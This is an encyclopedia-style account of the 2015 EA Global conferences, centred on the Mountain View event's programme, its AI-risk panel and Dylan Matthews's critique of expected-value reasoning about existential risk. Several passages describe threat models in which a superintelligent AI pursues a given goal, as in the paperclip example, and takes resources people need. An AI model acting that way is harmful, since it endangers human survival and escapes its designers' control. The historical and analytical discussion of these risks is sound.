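# EA Global 2015: the effective altruism conferences at Google, in Oxford and in Melbourne

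## How the Mountain View conference was organised and what was on its programme

Effective Altruism Global (EA Global) is a series of conferences for the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The series took its name in 2015, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford, ran three conferences within about a month. The first and largest took place from 31 July to 2 August at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California; Melbourne and Oxford followed. The Mountain View conference had about thirty sessions. Press coverage centred on one of them, a panel about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence whose speakers included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and on a critical article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had attended.

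### Effective altruism in 2015

The movement's name was less than four years old. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, people around two young charities, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, voted in December 2011 to name the charities' new umbrella organisation the "Centre for Effective Altruism". They did not plan for "effective altruism" to become the name of a movement. By November 2015, .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* had found 2,352 people who identified as effective altruists, about three times as many as the year before, though some of the increase may be due only to the survey reaching more people.

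GiveWell was older, founded in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former analysts at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Its staff look for cheap, well-tested ways to reduce extreme poverty, then recommend nonprofits that use them and could do more with extra money. For example, GiveWell found that mosquito nets against malaria were a great investment but microloans were not, according to Nico Pitney's July 2015 preview of the conference in HuffPost, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*. GiveWell had moved $28 million to its recommended charities in 2014. Its largest donor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

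Giving What We Can (2015) asked people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their lifetime income to effective charities. In a fundraising appeal that spring, it estimated that every $1 it had spent had moved about $6 to such charities, and that the long-run figure would be closer to $60. The higher figure presumably includes money members had pledged but not yet given, so it depends on them keeping their pledges for decades.

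80,000 Hours, named after the length of a typical working life, coached young people on choosing careers with a large social impact. It sometimes recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The Open Philanthropy Project, which began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and also had Moskovitz's backing, took the same approach to areas such as criminal justice reform, factory farming and science funding.

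Effective altruists compare remedies for a single problem, such as nets and microloans. They also compare whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk (the risk that very advanced AI causes a global catastrophe), to decide which should get resources first. They call this cause prioritisation. Some of them conclude that the first priority should be existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

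### From the Summits to EA Global

The movement had already held two conferences under the name Effective Altruism Summit. Leverage Research, a research group that was part of the movement, organised and hosted the first in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 June to 6 July 2013. The week after, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, wrote *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, which listed poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and work on the movement itself. GiveWell, Giving What We Can and MIRI all had people at the Summit, so AI risk was already one of the movement's concerns before 2015.

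For 2014 the organisers split the event into a small retreat, from 27 July to 1 August, and a two-day conference that weekend. The announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), described rationality and existential risk reduction as part of the movement "more than ever". LessWrong's readers were unusually interested in both, so the line was partly a pitch to them. The philosopher Peter Singer addressed one of the early Summits by Skype. An attendee's notes for The Life You Can Save, *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1*, record the advice that, when recruiting, effective altruists should remember that other people do not think as they do and present their ideas accessibly.

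CEA took over the Summit for 2015. In December 2014 its outreach team, Effective Altruism Outreach, asked donors for £139,000 to fund a year of projects, including a "reimagining" of the Summit as three linked conferences on three continents. The plan also covered a fund for new projects, EA Ventures, and the launch of two books, one by Singer and one by William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* came out on 28 July 2015, three days before the Mountain View conference opened.

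One reader of the plan thought it resembled "throwing everything but the kitchen sink" and asked whether CEA might become a single point of failure for the movement. Another saw the takeover of the Summit from Leverage as a possible example of this, though a reasonable one if the event would not otherwise have happened. CEA staff replied that they had already spun off two charities and that a smaller share of the movement's workers worked at CEA than ever before. The handover kept some continuity with Leverage. Tyler Alterman, who was at Leverage when the CEA team published the plan, worked closely with the team and was president of EA Global by the following July.

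### Place, price and attendance

The team first planned to hold the three conferences simultaneously. By the time it published *Save the date for EA Global in August*, it had spread them over a month, with different content at each, and it encouraged people to attend more than one. Each had only "a few hundred spots", and the organisers advised people to apply early. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* gave supporters a deadline of 10 June, but Alterman was still inviting applications in mid-July in *New EA Global* (2015). That post, about the Oxford programme, also advertised extensive financial aid and a price $200 lower than the previous year's.

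Alterman told HuffPost that Google probably had more effective altruists than any other company in the world. Alterman attributed this to "an optimization meme" in the movement: people who wanted to do the most good with every dollar and hour tended to be programmers or to work in finance, where they already thought that way. Google staff also took part in the programme. Amy Labenz, who produced the following year's conference, called the Google site "sprawling" in *Review of EA Global 2016*, and Berkeley's more compact layout was one of the main reasons for moving there.

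Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) opens with Cat Lavigne, another of the organisers, addressing the attendees. The number of attendees is uncertain. Melody Guan, who attended and wrote about the weekend for HuffPost, put it at 400. *Food Choices at EA Global* (2015), by another attendee, mentioned in passing that it was impossible to meet 600 people's dietary requirements. Neither figure is an official count. Labenz described the 2016 conference, with just over 1,000 people, as the movement's largest gathering to date, so Mountain View must have been smaller. Effective Altruism Outreach (2015) reported a 400 per cent rise in total attendance over the 2014 Summit, but that compares three conferences with one.

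### The programme

*EA Global Videos* (2015) is the fullest guide to the sessions. Jeff Kaufman, one of the speakers, compiled this index in November 2015 because the recordings were hard to find. MacAskill (2015) opened the conference with an introduction to effective altruism, its history and its virtues. Rob Wiblin of CEA then introduced the "Big Picture" track, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours introduced "What to Do" and Kerry Vaughan of EA Ventures introduced "The Future of EA". Sixteen organisations gave updates on their work in two rounds.

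Jacqueline Fuller, the head of Google's philanthropic arm, spoke on "The Future of Philanthropy" just before the AI panel. Fuller directed about $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy, several times what GiveWell had moved in 2014. The session on global poverty had three speakers: Kaufman, Eva Vivalt of AidGrade, which compares the results of development programmes, and Michael Faye, a co-founder of GiveDirectly, which gives large, unconditional sums of cash to extremely poor people in Africa. Pitney acknowledged that giving cash this way might look radical at first glance, but called it one of the most thoroughly researched and consistently effective ways to fight poverty.

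Matt Wage represented earning to give. He had turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford in 2012 to become a trader on Wall Street, and in his first year he gave away over $100,000, about half of his pre-tax income. Pitney quoted the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof on why this might do more good than working for a charity. One of the main recipients of Wage's donations was the Against Malaria Foundation, which by one analyst's calculation could save a child's life for about $3,340. At that price, $100,000 a year would save about thirty children a year, and Kristof inferred that Wage might save more lives as a donor than as an aid worker. The comparison depends heavily on the cost estimate, and also on how much one more aid worker would have achieved, for which Kristof gave no figure in the passage.

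One session was on farm animals, with Jacy Anthis of Animal Charity Evaluators, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Nick Cooney of The Humane League, an animal protection group. Before the conference, HuffPost made the case that Americans kill over 9 billion farm animals a year for food, that virtually all of them are raised on factory farms, and that even large animal welfare groups spend relatively little on protecting them. Effective altruists consider large problems with little funding promising to work on.

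Relations with animal advocates were nonetheless strained. The dates clashed with the National Animal Rights Conference, as a commenter pointed out when the organisers announced them. Kaufman recounted in *Meat at EA Global* (2015) that the organisers had promised activists an all-vegan event, but told them a few days beforehand that there would be some animal products, including meat. The regular food lines offered mostly vegan food and no meat, and people who wanted meat fetched it from a separate area.

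Kaufman thought this a fair compromise and compared it to an imaginary conference of effective altruists in 1915 at which some attendees wanted to ban alcohol. Serving alcohol only at a separate counter, he thought, would respect them without implying that the whole movement had reached a conclusion. A blogger named Kelsey had argued instead that people can tolerate others doing what they think is wrong and still reasonably object when the conference pays for it and officially approves of it. The attendee who wrote *Food Choices at EA Global* first sided with the organisers but then had second thoughts, suspecting that some omnivores insisted on meat because giving it up for moral reasons would mean admitting that eating it was wrong. The post proposed an experiment for future events: omnivores would be randomly given either meat or the best substitute, then rate the meal and guess which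 it was.

Several sessions were about how to do good rather than which problem to work on. Matthew Gentzel and Rajesh Mirchandani of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, spoke on policy change. Todd led a session on the mistakes effective altruists make with their careers, and Guan also mentions workshops on career choice. Karnofsky (2015) explained the Open Philanthropy Project. In a session on entrepreneurship, Boeree (2015), a professional poker player, discussed how hard it was to bring the movement's ideas to a very different community through the charity Raising for Effective Giving.

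Organisers of local groups had a panel on running a chapter. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 years of EA Global* (2025), Julia Wise, who later worked on community health at the centre, remembered a speaker at that first EA Global predicting local groups all over the world. Pitney and Matthews, who both wrote about the conference, were both on a panel about the media.

The most unusual booking was Olivia Fox Cabane, the author of *The Charisma Myth*, a book on how to become charismatic. Alterman admitted to Pitney that the choice was counterintuitive and joked that social skills were "kind of at a premium" among effective altruists. The serious argument was that someone who recruits several talented people to an important problem may do more good than by working on it alone, so it is worth learning anything that makes a person better at recruiting, including charisma. Cabane does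 not appear in Kaufman's index, which also leaves out the career workshops.

### How much of it was about AI

*EA Global Videos* has 31 headings, of which only one, the panel with Musk, is wholly about AI. Including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's talk "Astronomical Stakes" and a session on how to make a difference in existential risk makes three, or about 10 per cent. Sixteen groups gave updates, including three concerned with existential risk: MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

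Counting headings is a crude measure, since it gives an introduction to a track the same weight as a panel with a famous billionaire. But it shows how little of the programme went to any single cause. Poverty had two headings at most, counting Fuller's talk, and animal advocacy had one. Close to half of all headings were about the movement itself, covering its organisations, its chapters and how to explain it to outsiders. AI took up a small part of the conference, but existential risk as a whole had more headings than any other cause.

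Publicity added to the emphasis on AI. Labenz wrote in 2016 that Musk had taken part in a "side event" on AI, and had become the face of the conference because the team featured him prominently in some of its marketing. Labenz thought this contributed heavily to the unintended impression that EA Global was about technology and AI risk. MIRI was already calling Musk the keynote speaker in June, and Pitney's preview had Musk's name in the headline, although most of it dealt with charities, careers and farm animals.

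## The panel on AI risk with Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Soares

The panel took place on 1 August, the second day of the conference. Its subject was superintelligence, a machine intelligence far more capable than humans in almost all domains. The panelists were Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and Nate Soares, who had been running MIRI for two months. Daniel Dewey of FHI moderated.

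### AI safety in mid-2015

Very few people worked on AI risk before 2015. In February 2014 Russell told an interviewer from what became the Open Philanthropy Project that there was little research on it. Earlier workshops on human-level AI had discussed whether anyone could build it, rather than how good or bad its effects might be. GiveWell's August 2015 review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

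Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience. In one example, an AI that manages a factory tries to make as many paperclips as possible, and ends up converting the Earth and then much of the observable universe into them. GiveWell thought this exact story unlikely but used it to explain a more general worry, which Russell shared. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, so a very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal might take resources that people need to survive. It might do so even if it understood what its designers meant, because it would be pursuing the goal they actually gave it.

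Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told students at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon", a remark quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

The Future of Life Institute lists all four panellists and Dewey as participants in a conference it held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It also lists Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of Google's AI company DeepMind. The institute kept the press out. The conference produced an open letter urging researchers to "maximize the societal benefit of AI". Russell drafted it, according to HuffPost, and hundreds of scientists signed it. The same month, Musk gave $10 million for research of this kind,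 about five times the combined budgets of MIRI and FHI, though the money was meant to last several years. The Open Philanthropy Project added $1.2 million.

Conn (2015), writing for the institute that December in *The AI Wars*, said that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". The institute had organised both the conference and the letter, so it had an interest in believing this. A researcher could also sign a letter about the benefits of AI without believing that superintelligence was dangerous or even possible. Better evidence of a change is that three of the main AI conferences, AAAI, IJCAI and NIPS, began to hold workshops or discussions on safety and ethics.

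By the summer the institute had awarded its first grants. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that one would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of technical work. Owain Evans of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI received $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences from their behavior, even when that behavior is irrational. Another $49,310 went to strategy research at AI Impacts. Russell also had a grant and had just become a research advisor to MIRI. Musk would therefore share the stage with people whose work, or whose colleagues' work, his donation supported.

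### The panellists' positions

All four panellists at EA Global already agreed that superintelligent computers were a threat, and the open question was what to do about it. Russell and Soares had been on a more mixed panel on 30 June at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, lists two other AI researchers, Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson. The question in that event's title was whether superintelligent computers were really a threat.

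In October 2014, Musk said that governments should begin regulating AI and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. He also worried about Google, whose offices hosted the panel. He was friends with its co-founder Larry Page, but told his biographer that Page "could produce something evil by accident".

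Russell wanted to change the aim of AI research so that researchers would judge a system by whether it did what people valued as well as by how capable it was. Bostrom thought most people were forming opinions on the subject too quickly. In a short essay, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he complained that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence, and that people kept bringing up science fiction in conversations about the future of AI.

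Soares had been a researcher at MIRI before he became its executive director on 1 June, replacing Luke Muehlhauser, who left for GiveWell. Two days after the panel, MIRI (2015) summarised the case he had been making that summer. It starts from the premise that humans have a fairly general ability to make scientific and technological progress, because people use largely the same faculties for organic chemistry as for other fields. Soares argued that machines could exceed humans in this ability, that their decisions would then shape the future, and that such machines would not be beneficial by default. Most of the disagreement is about the last step. Someone could accept the earlier steps and still expect engineers to correct a system's goals along the way, as they correct other faults.

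MIRI's work was mostly mathematical, but Soares did not think mathematics would be enough. In June, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked him what important work nobody was doing. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he named policy and international coordination. He wrote that someone has to make sure people build a safe AI, and that this is "a lot harder to do during an international arms race".

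### The questions from the community

Dewey invited the forum's users to submit questions for the panel and promised to include some of them. He described the panel's subject as the relationship between effective altruism, "astronomical stakes" and AI.

One person asked whether AI safety was short of money or of researchers. Musk had just given $10 million and MIRI was running a fundraising drive, so a technically able person might do more good by joining the field than by earning to give. Another user suggested that people apply to MIRI and say how much they would donate if rejected, so that MIRI could choose between the person and the money. Others asked which careers would suit people without a talent for mathematics or decision theory, and whether universities that used Russell's textbook should teach a course on AI safety. Someone also complained that the movement's charity evaluators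 were still reluctant to recommend work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had written a long critique of MIRI in 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

Several questions were about governments. One user expected the United States, and probably China, to be heavily involved in developing human-level AI because it would be expensive and militarily valuable. The user asked whether it was time to set up an official process for international coordination, and whether that was realistic. Another thought that even the most optimistic versions of superintelligence conflicted with the values of present-day society, and asked why there was not more discussion of how AI could be "regulated, delayed and stopped". A third asked whether humanity was more likely to be wiped out in a world with human-level AI or one without it.

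The most technical questions came from a user who admitted to not having followed the subject closely. The user reasoned that if computer hardware is slow and expensive when human-level AI arrives, only a few copies can run, and society has more time to adjust. The user asked whether the hardware industry could be slowed down, for example by Musk hiring semiconductor researchers away to work on batteries or rockets, but recognized that the resulting shortage of researchers would push up wages and attract more students to the industry.

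The same user doubted that AI would improve itself abruptly. At some point, the user argued, an AI will be only as good at AI research as all the world's human researchers together, so why would it make extremely fast progress when they had not? This is a reasonable challenge, but it overlooks that a program's owners could copy it, run it faster or give it more hardware, which they can't do with a research community. The user then improved the question by asking whether progress would come from a few big insights, which would make a sudden jump more likely, or from many small improvements.

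### What the panel discussed

It is unclear which of these questions Dewey asked, and only fragments of the discussion are easy to find. The clearest direct quotation is in Guan's HuffPost article of 3 August, where Russell says AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race".

Dylan Matthews described another exchange in Vox. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem so distant that there was no point in working on it yet. Russell asked the audience to imagine that governments, universities and companies were already spending billions on a plan to populate Mars. In that case, he said, it would be sensible to ask what the settlers would breathe. Musk, who founded SpaceX to settle Mars, smirked. Russell's reply is an argument against the claim that nobody needs to think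 about the problem yet, but it does not show that superintelligence is near.

Tess Townsend's report in the business magazine Inc., also from 3 August, has the headline "Elon Musk: AI Is Going to Happen. Let's Prepare For It". The headline is at best a paraphrase, but if it is accurate, Musk did not expect anyone to stop AI, which would partly answer the question about delaying it. Bostrom's and Soares's positions are easier to establish from their writing that year than from reports of the panel.

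A recording would settle most of this, but the organisers evidently did not release it with the others. The forum user Xerxes asked for the video in September and October 2015. In November Jeff Kaufman marked the panel as "missing" in *EA Global Videos*, and it was still missing when he last updated the index in August 2016, by which time most of the other recordings were on YouTube. He marked eight other talks and sessions as missing too, so there is no particular reason to think that anyone withheld this one because of what was said. A well-known video of Musk, Bostrom and Russell discussing superintelligence is from a different event, a nine-person panel at Asilomar in California that did not include Soares. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) describes that panel.

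Bostrom's own talk does survive. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Invited Keynote Speaker* (2015) gives its title as "Astronomical Stakes, Big Picture". Fuller's talk and then the panel followed it in the programme. The title refers to an argument Bostrom had been making since 2003 that the future could contain so many people that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would matter enormously. This explains why effective altruists might care about a risk that many experts thought remote. It does not show how large the risk from AI is, or whether anyone in 2015 knew how to reduce it.

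### The press coverage

The panel got less press coverage than its reputation suggests. Inc., HuffPost and Vox published reports by people who attended the conference. In the Vox article, Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) was a one-minute summary of that article. Philanthropy Daily (2015) mostly quoted Matthews, and Boing Boing readers argued about his article in *Effective Altruism bogged down in semantic games*.

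Two of the three outlets with first-hand reports had close links to the event. Guan chaired Harvard Effective Altruism, according to the Future of Life Institute's short biography *Melody Guan*, and Matthews spoke at the conference. Most of the later coverage was about Matthews's criticism of the movement, and very little of it dealt with what the panellists had said about AI.

### The panellists since 2015

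In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit research project. Lashinsky (2015) was unimpressed by its founders' fears and thought history showed that humans eventually harness technology. There is no evidence that the panel led to OpenAI, and Musk had been publicly voicing worries about AI for more than a year. At Asilomar in 2017 he gave his own answer to the question about abrupt progress, saying that once an AI matched the cleverest human, it might surpass humanity as a whole within days.

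Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Glad People Are 'Taking AI Seriously'* notes, and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent while raising billions of dollars for xAI, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported. In July 2025 he still thought AI would most likely be good, and wanted to be alive to see it even if it was not, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. His stated view of the danger has changed less than his role. In 2015 he funded other people's research on AI safety, and by 2026 critics were arguing about the lack of AI safety at his own company, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

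Russell developed his position in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from them. He made the case again in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* (2020), and spoke near Bletchley Park in 2023 on the afternoon before the first international AI Safety Summit.

Soares has since become much more pessimistic. In 2015 he asked for more coordination so that someone could build a safe superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, ask governments to stop anyone from building one. Soares, now MIRI's president, discussed the book with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*.

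Bostrom, whose institute FHI closed in 2024, has moved the other way. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argued that during a long delay people alive now would die of causes that superintelligence might cure. He considered only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out the future generations on whom his argument about astronomical stakes depends. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

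The forum user who asked in 2015 why people were not discussing how to delay AI would find more such discussion now. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Musk was among its backers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause but accepts regulation and short delays, two of the three things the forum user asked about. Soares wants development to stop.

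## Dylan Matthews's criticism and the dispute over AI risk and poverty

Matthews's article appeared in Vox on 10 August 2015, eight days after the Mountain View conference ended. He was sympathetic to effective altruism and had written before about people who earned to give. He called effective altruism a powerful idea that had already saved lives, credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence, and admired effective altruists for taking animal suffering seriously without "PETA-style posturing". The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that he also found The Humane League's work for farm animals encouraging.

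Matthews worried that the movement, which he thought had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty, was turning into a way of funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He thought that people had made up the probabilities behind this view, and that research on AI safety might bring dangerous AI closer. He found the movement "very white, very male" and suspected that its conclusions suited its members, many of whom worked in technology. He also thought it was putting too much effort into its own growth.

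The tone of the AI advocates also bothered Matthews. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, quoted some of Matthews's harsher lines, including one about "the vehemence with which AI worriers asserted the cause's priority". Matthews wrote that existential risk had dominated the conference. The programme does not support this, but his impression came partly from talking to attendees. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalled that most of those conversations had been about AI.

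### The arithmetic behind "rounding error"

Part of the case was a comparison of populations, which Boing Boing reprinted from the article. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, the total could reach 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion would make up 0.0036 per cent of it.

The more extreme figures came from Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom was calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If people learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers, he estimated, the future could contain 10^54 years of human life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years each. Suppose that this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that someone reduces existential risk by one billionth of one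 billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The expected gain is:

10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom himself valued the reduction at only a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, and Matthews repeated this figure. A user asked about the difference on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another user redid the arithmetic and agreed that Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of 10^10. A more modest calculation in Bostrom's paper is correct, since 10^16 lives times one millionth of one percentage point is 10^8, or a hundred times a million. No step in the larger calculation accounts for the missing factor of ten billion, so it is probably a slip, and correcting it strengthens Bostrom's conclusion.

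Matthews objected that nobody understands AI well enough to know how much a donation reduces the risk. Without the 1 per cent discount, which he left out, a $1,000 donation to MIRI saves 10^35 expected lives if it reduces the probability that AI kills everyone by 10^-17. If it reduces the probability by 10^-65, it saves 10^-13 expected lives, or practically none.

Alexander replied two days later, in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, that the second figure is not a believable probability for anything. He counted it as 10^-66 and made up an event to match. A tornado sucks an AI researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then settles on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for all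 this and got 10^-65, ten times likelier than the donation working. (Matthews's own answer implies 10^-65 too, so the two are equally likely, which hardly spoils the joke.)

Alexander has the better argument. At the $3,340 per life quoted in 2015, $1,000 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.3 lives. If 10^52 lives are at stake, giving the same amount to MIRI saves more lives in expectation as long as it reduces the risk by more than about 3 × 10^-53. A donor can be very unsure of the effect and still be confident that it is larger than that.

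But this assumes that the gift reduces the risk. If it might also increase the risk, then 10^52 multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, and the case for the gift depends on which is more likely. Matthews's worry that safety research could speed up AI is therefore a stronger objection than his point about how small the reduction in risk might be.

The figure of 10^52 is also open to question. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they neglect the other dangers humanity would still face after a risk was reduced. For example, if 10 billion people lived in each century and humanity had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each, it would last about 100 centuries on average, giving 10^12 future lives. That is over a hundred times the number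 of people alive today, but far less than 10^52.

### Pascal's mugging

Matthews also objected to the reasoning itself. When he raised doubts, attendees commonly answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than poverty, because so many future people were at stake. The blogger Ball (2021) reprinted Matthews's response in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. Matthews imagined a wizard who says humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, multiplying the tiny chance that he is telling the truth by 10^52 lives makes the spell seem well worth the $10. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration.

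Alexander agreed that such arguments were shaky, and wrote that the AI risk movement seldom used them. He was still wary of dismissing a calculation because its result was strange. Calculations had led effective altruists to other odd conclusions, such as that someone who wants to reduce suffering should focus on chickens, a cause Matthews also cared about. Alexander thought that if people could add zeroes until they got back to their original intuition, they would "miss out on the entire movement". But he didn't fully follow such calculations in his own giving. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and called this a "sanity-preserving exception".

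Ryan Carey, who wrote one of the first replies on the forum, thought the case for AI safety did not depend on tiny probabilities. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people, whether AI might remain only a tool, and what a "friendly" machine would be. Carey answered each question, but his main point was that such doubts are a reason to put the probability somewhere nearer 50 per cent, not at 10^-50. He noted that in surveys the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050.

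Carey also borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin. One volunteer on a US presidential campaign has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, and nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging. Bostrom used the same comparison to clarify a remark he had made on the panel. He had told the audience that they had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, which Matthews and others took to mean that a catastrophe was improbable. Bostrom explained to MIRI, for *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), that he meant the chance of any one person preventing a catastrophe.

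MIRI's staff rejected the idea of donating to MIRI "just in case". They believed that a catastrophe was likely if nobody worked to prevent it, and wrote that they would prioritize other projects if they thought it very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had devised Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, had rejected this kind of reasoning about existential risk in 2013. He thought that if one danger has only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate, some other danger of equal size is probably more likely and deserves the attention instead.

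The argument can work even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. A project with a one-in-ten-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive today would save an expected 800 lives. Saving that many with malaria nets, at $3,340 per life, would cost about $2.7 million, so the project would be worth that much.

Carey was right that the case for AI safety does not have to be a Pascal's mugging. But Matthews was answering an argument that attendees had made to him and that Bostrom had published. His complaint about precision also still applies, though on a smaller scale. Under the illustration's assumptions, $1,000 given to AI safety does more good than the same sum spent on nets only if it reduces the risk by at least one in 27 billion. That figure isn't absurd, but nobody in 2015 could measure such a reduction, and an honest guess might have been off by a factor of a hundred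 in either direction.

### Could anyone tell whether the work was helping?

Jeff Kaufman had raised a related problem in a talk at the conference. The published version, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), began by comparing the cost of preventing one death. The US Environmental Protection Agency would accept costs of up to $9.1 million, while GiveWell's rough estimate for malaria nets was $2,300, about 4,000 times less. Deworming gave someone a year of healthy life for about $75.

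Kaufman accepted that AI risk was neglected, which counted in its favour, but objected that the people working on it lacked feedback. They might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, work out which theorems would help, prove them, and win praise from other mathematicians. If they had chosen the wrong theorems, they would have no way to find out: "Everything will still seem like it's going well." By contrast, scientists understood the risk from asteroids well enough to make progress, so governments already funded that work. Kaufman thought there might be a good cause somewhere in between, but did not know of one.

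This is a better argument against funding AI safety than the one about zeroes, because it concerns what the money achieves and does not depend on how many people will live in the future. It applies best to the mathematical research MIRI was doing, and less well to persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously, where success is easier to see.

Matthews also suggested that work on AI risk could backfire. He struggled to think of any response except more AI research, which might make a catastrophe more likely. Carey replied that people were also talking to politicians, forecasting the technology's development and rallying researchers. Within AI research, the aim was for safety to advance faster than capability. Stuart Russell, for instance, had advocated more work on machines that infer people's goals from their behaviour and less on fine-tuning neural networks.

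Carey showed that safety work need not speed up AI, but later evidence is less reassuring. In a 2026 forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one user suggested that early safety advocates may have made the race between AI companies start sooner and move faster by introducing DeepMind's founders to each other and helping to start OpenAI. The user had not studied the history closely enough to decide whether the harm outweighed the good.

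### Computer scientists and their interests

Matthews joked, "at the risk of overgeneralizing", that the movement's computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science was the way to save the world. Carey complained that critics would call people worried about AI self-serving if they were computer scientists and uninformed if they were not.

A forum post a few months later disputed the history of concern about AI risk. Its author, who had been studying genetics and economics when AI risk first became a worry, remembered the early believers as mainly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. Computer scientists were, if anything, slower to become concerned. The author also doubted that believing in AI risk was flattering. Most early believers saw no clear solution and felt unqualified to look for one, so they tended to become despondent. A commenter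 added that computer scientists who wanted money and glory would do better to believe in earning to give, since the money was in companies.

This is mostly one participant's memory, but it is a fair answer to the charge that computer scientists invented the cause to make themselves important. It doesn't address Matthews's broader suspicion that a movement with so narrow a membership would have blind spots. CEA staff didn't try to rebut that suspicion in their reply, which described effective altruism as a "big tent". They agreed that the movement should become more diverse and mentioned that one employee worked on this full-time. A narrow membership is a good reason to examine the movement's arguments more closely, but we can't tell from it whether they are wrong.

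### Whether poverty was losing out

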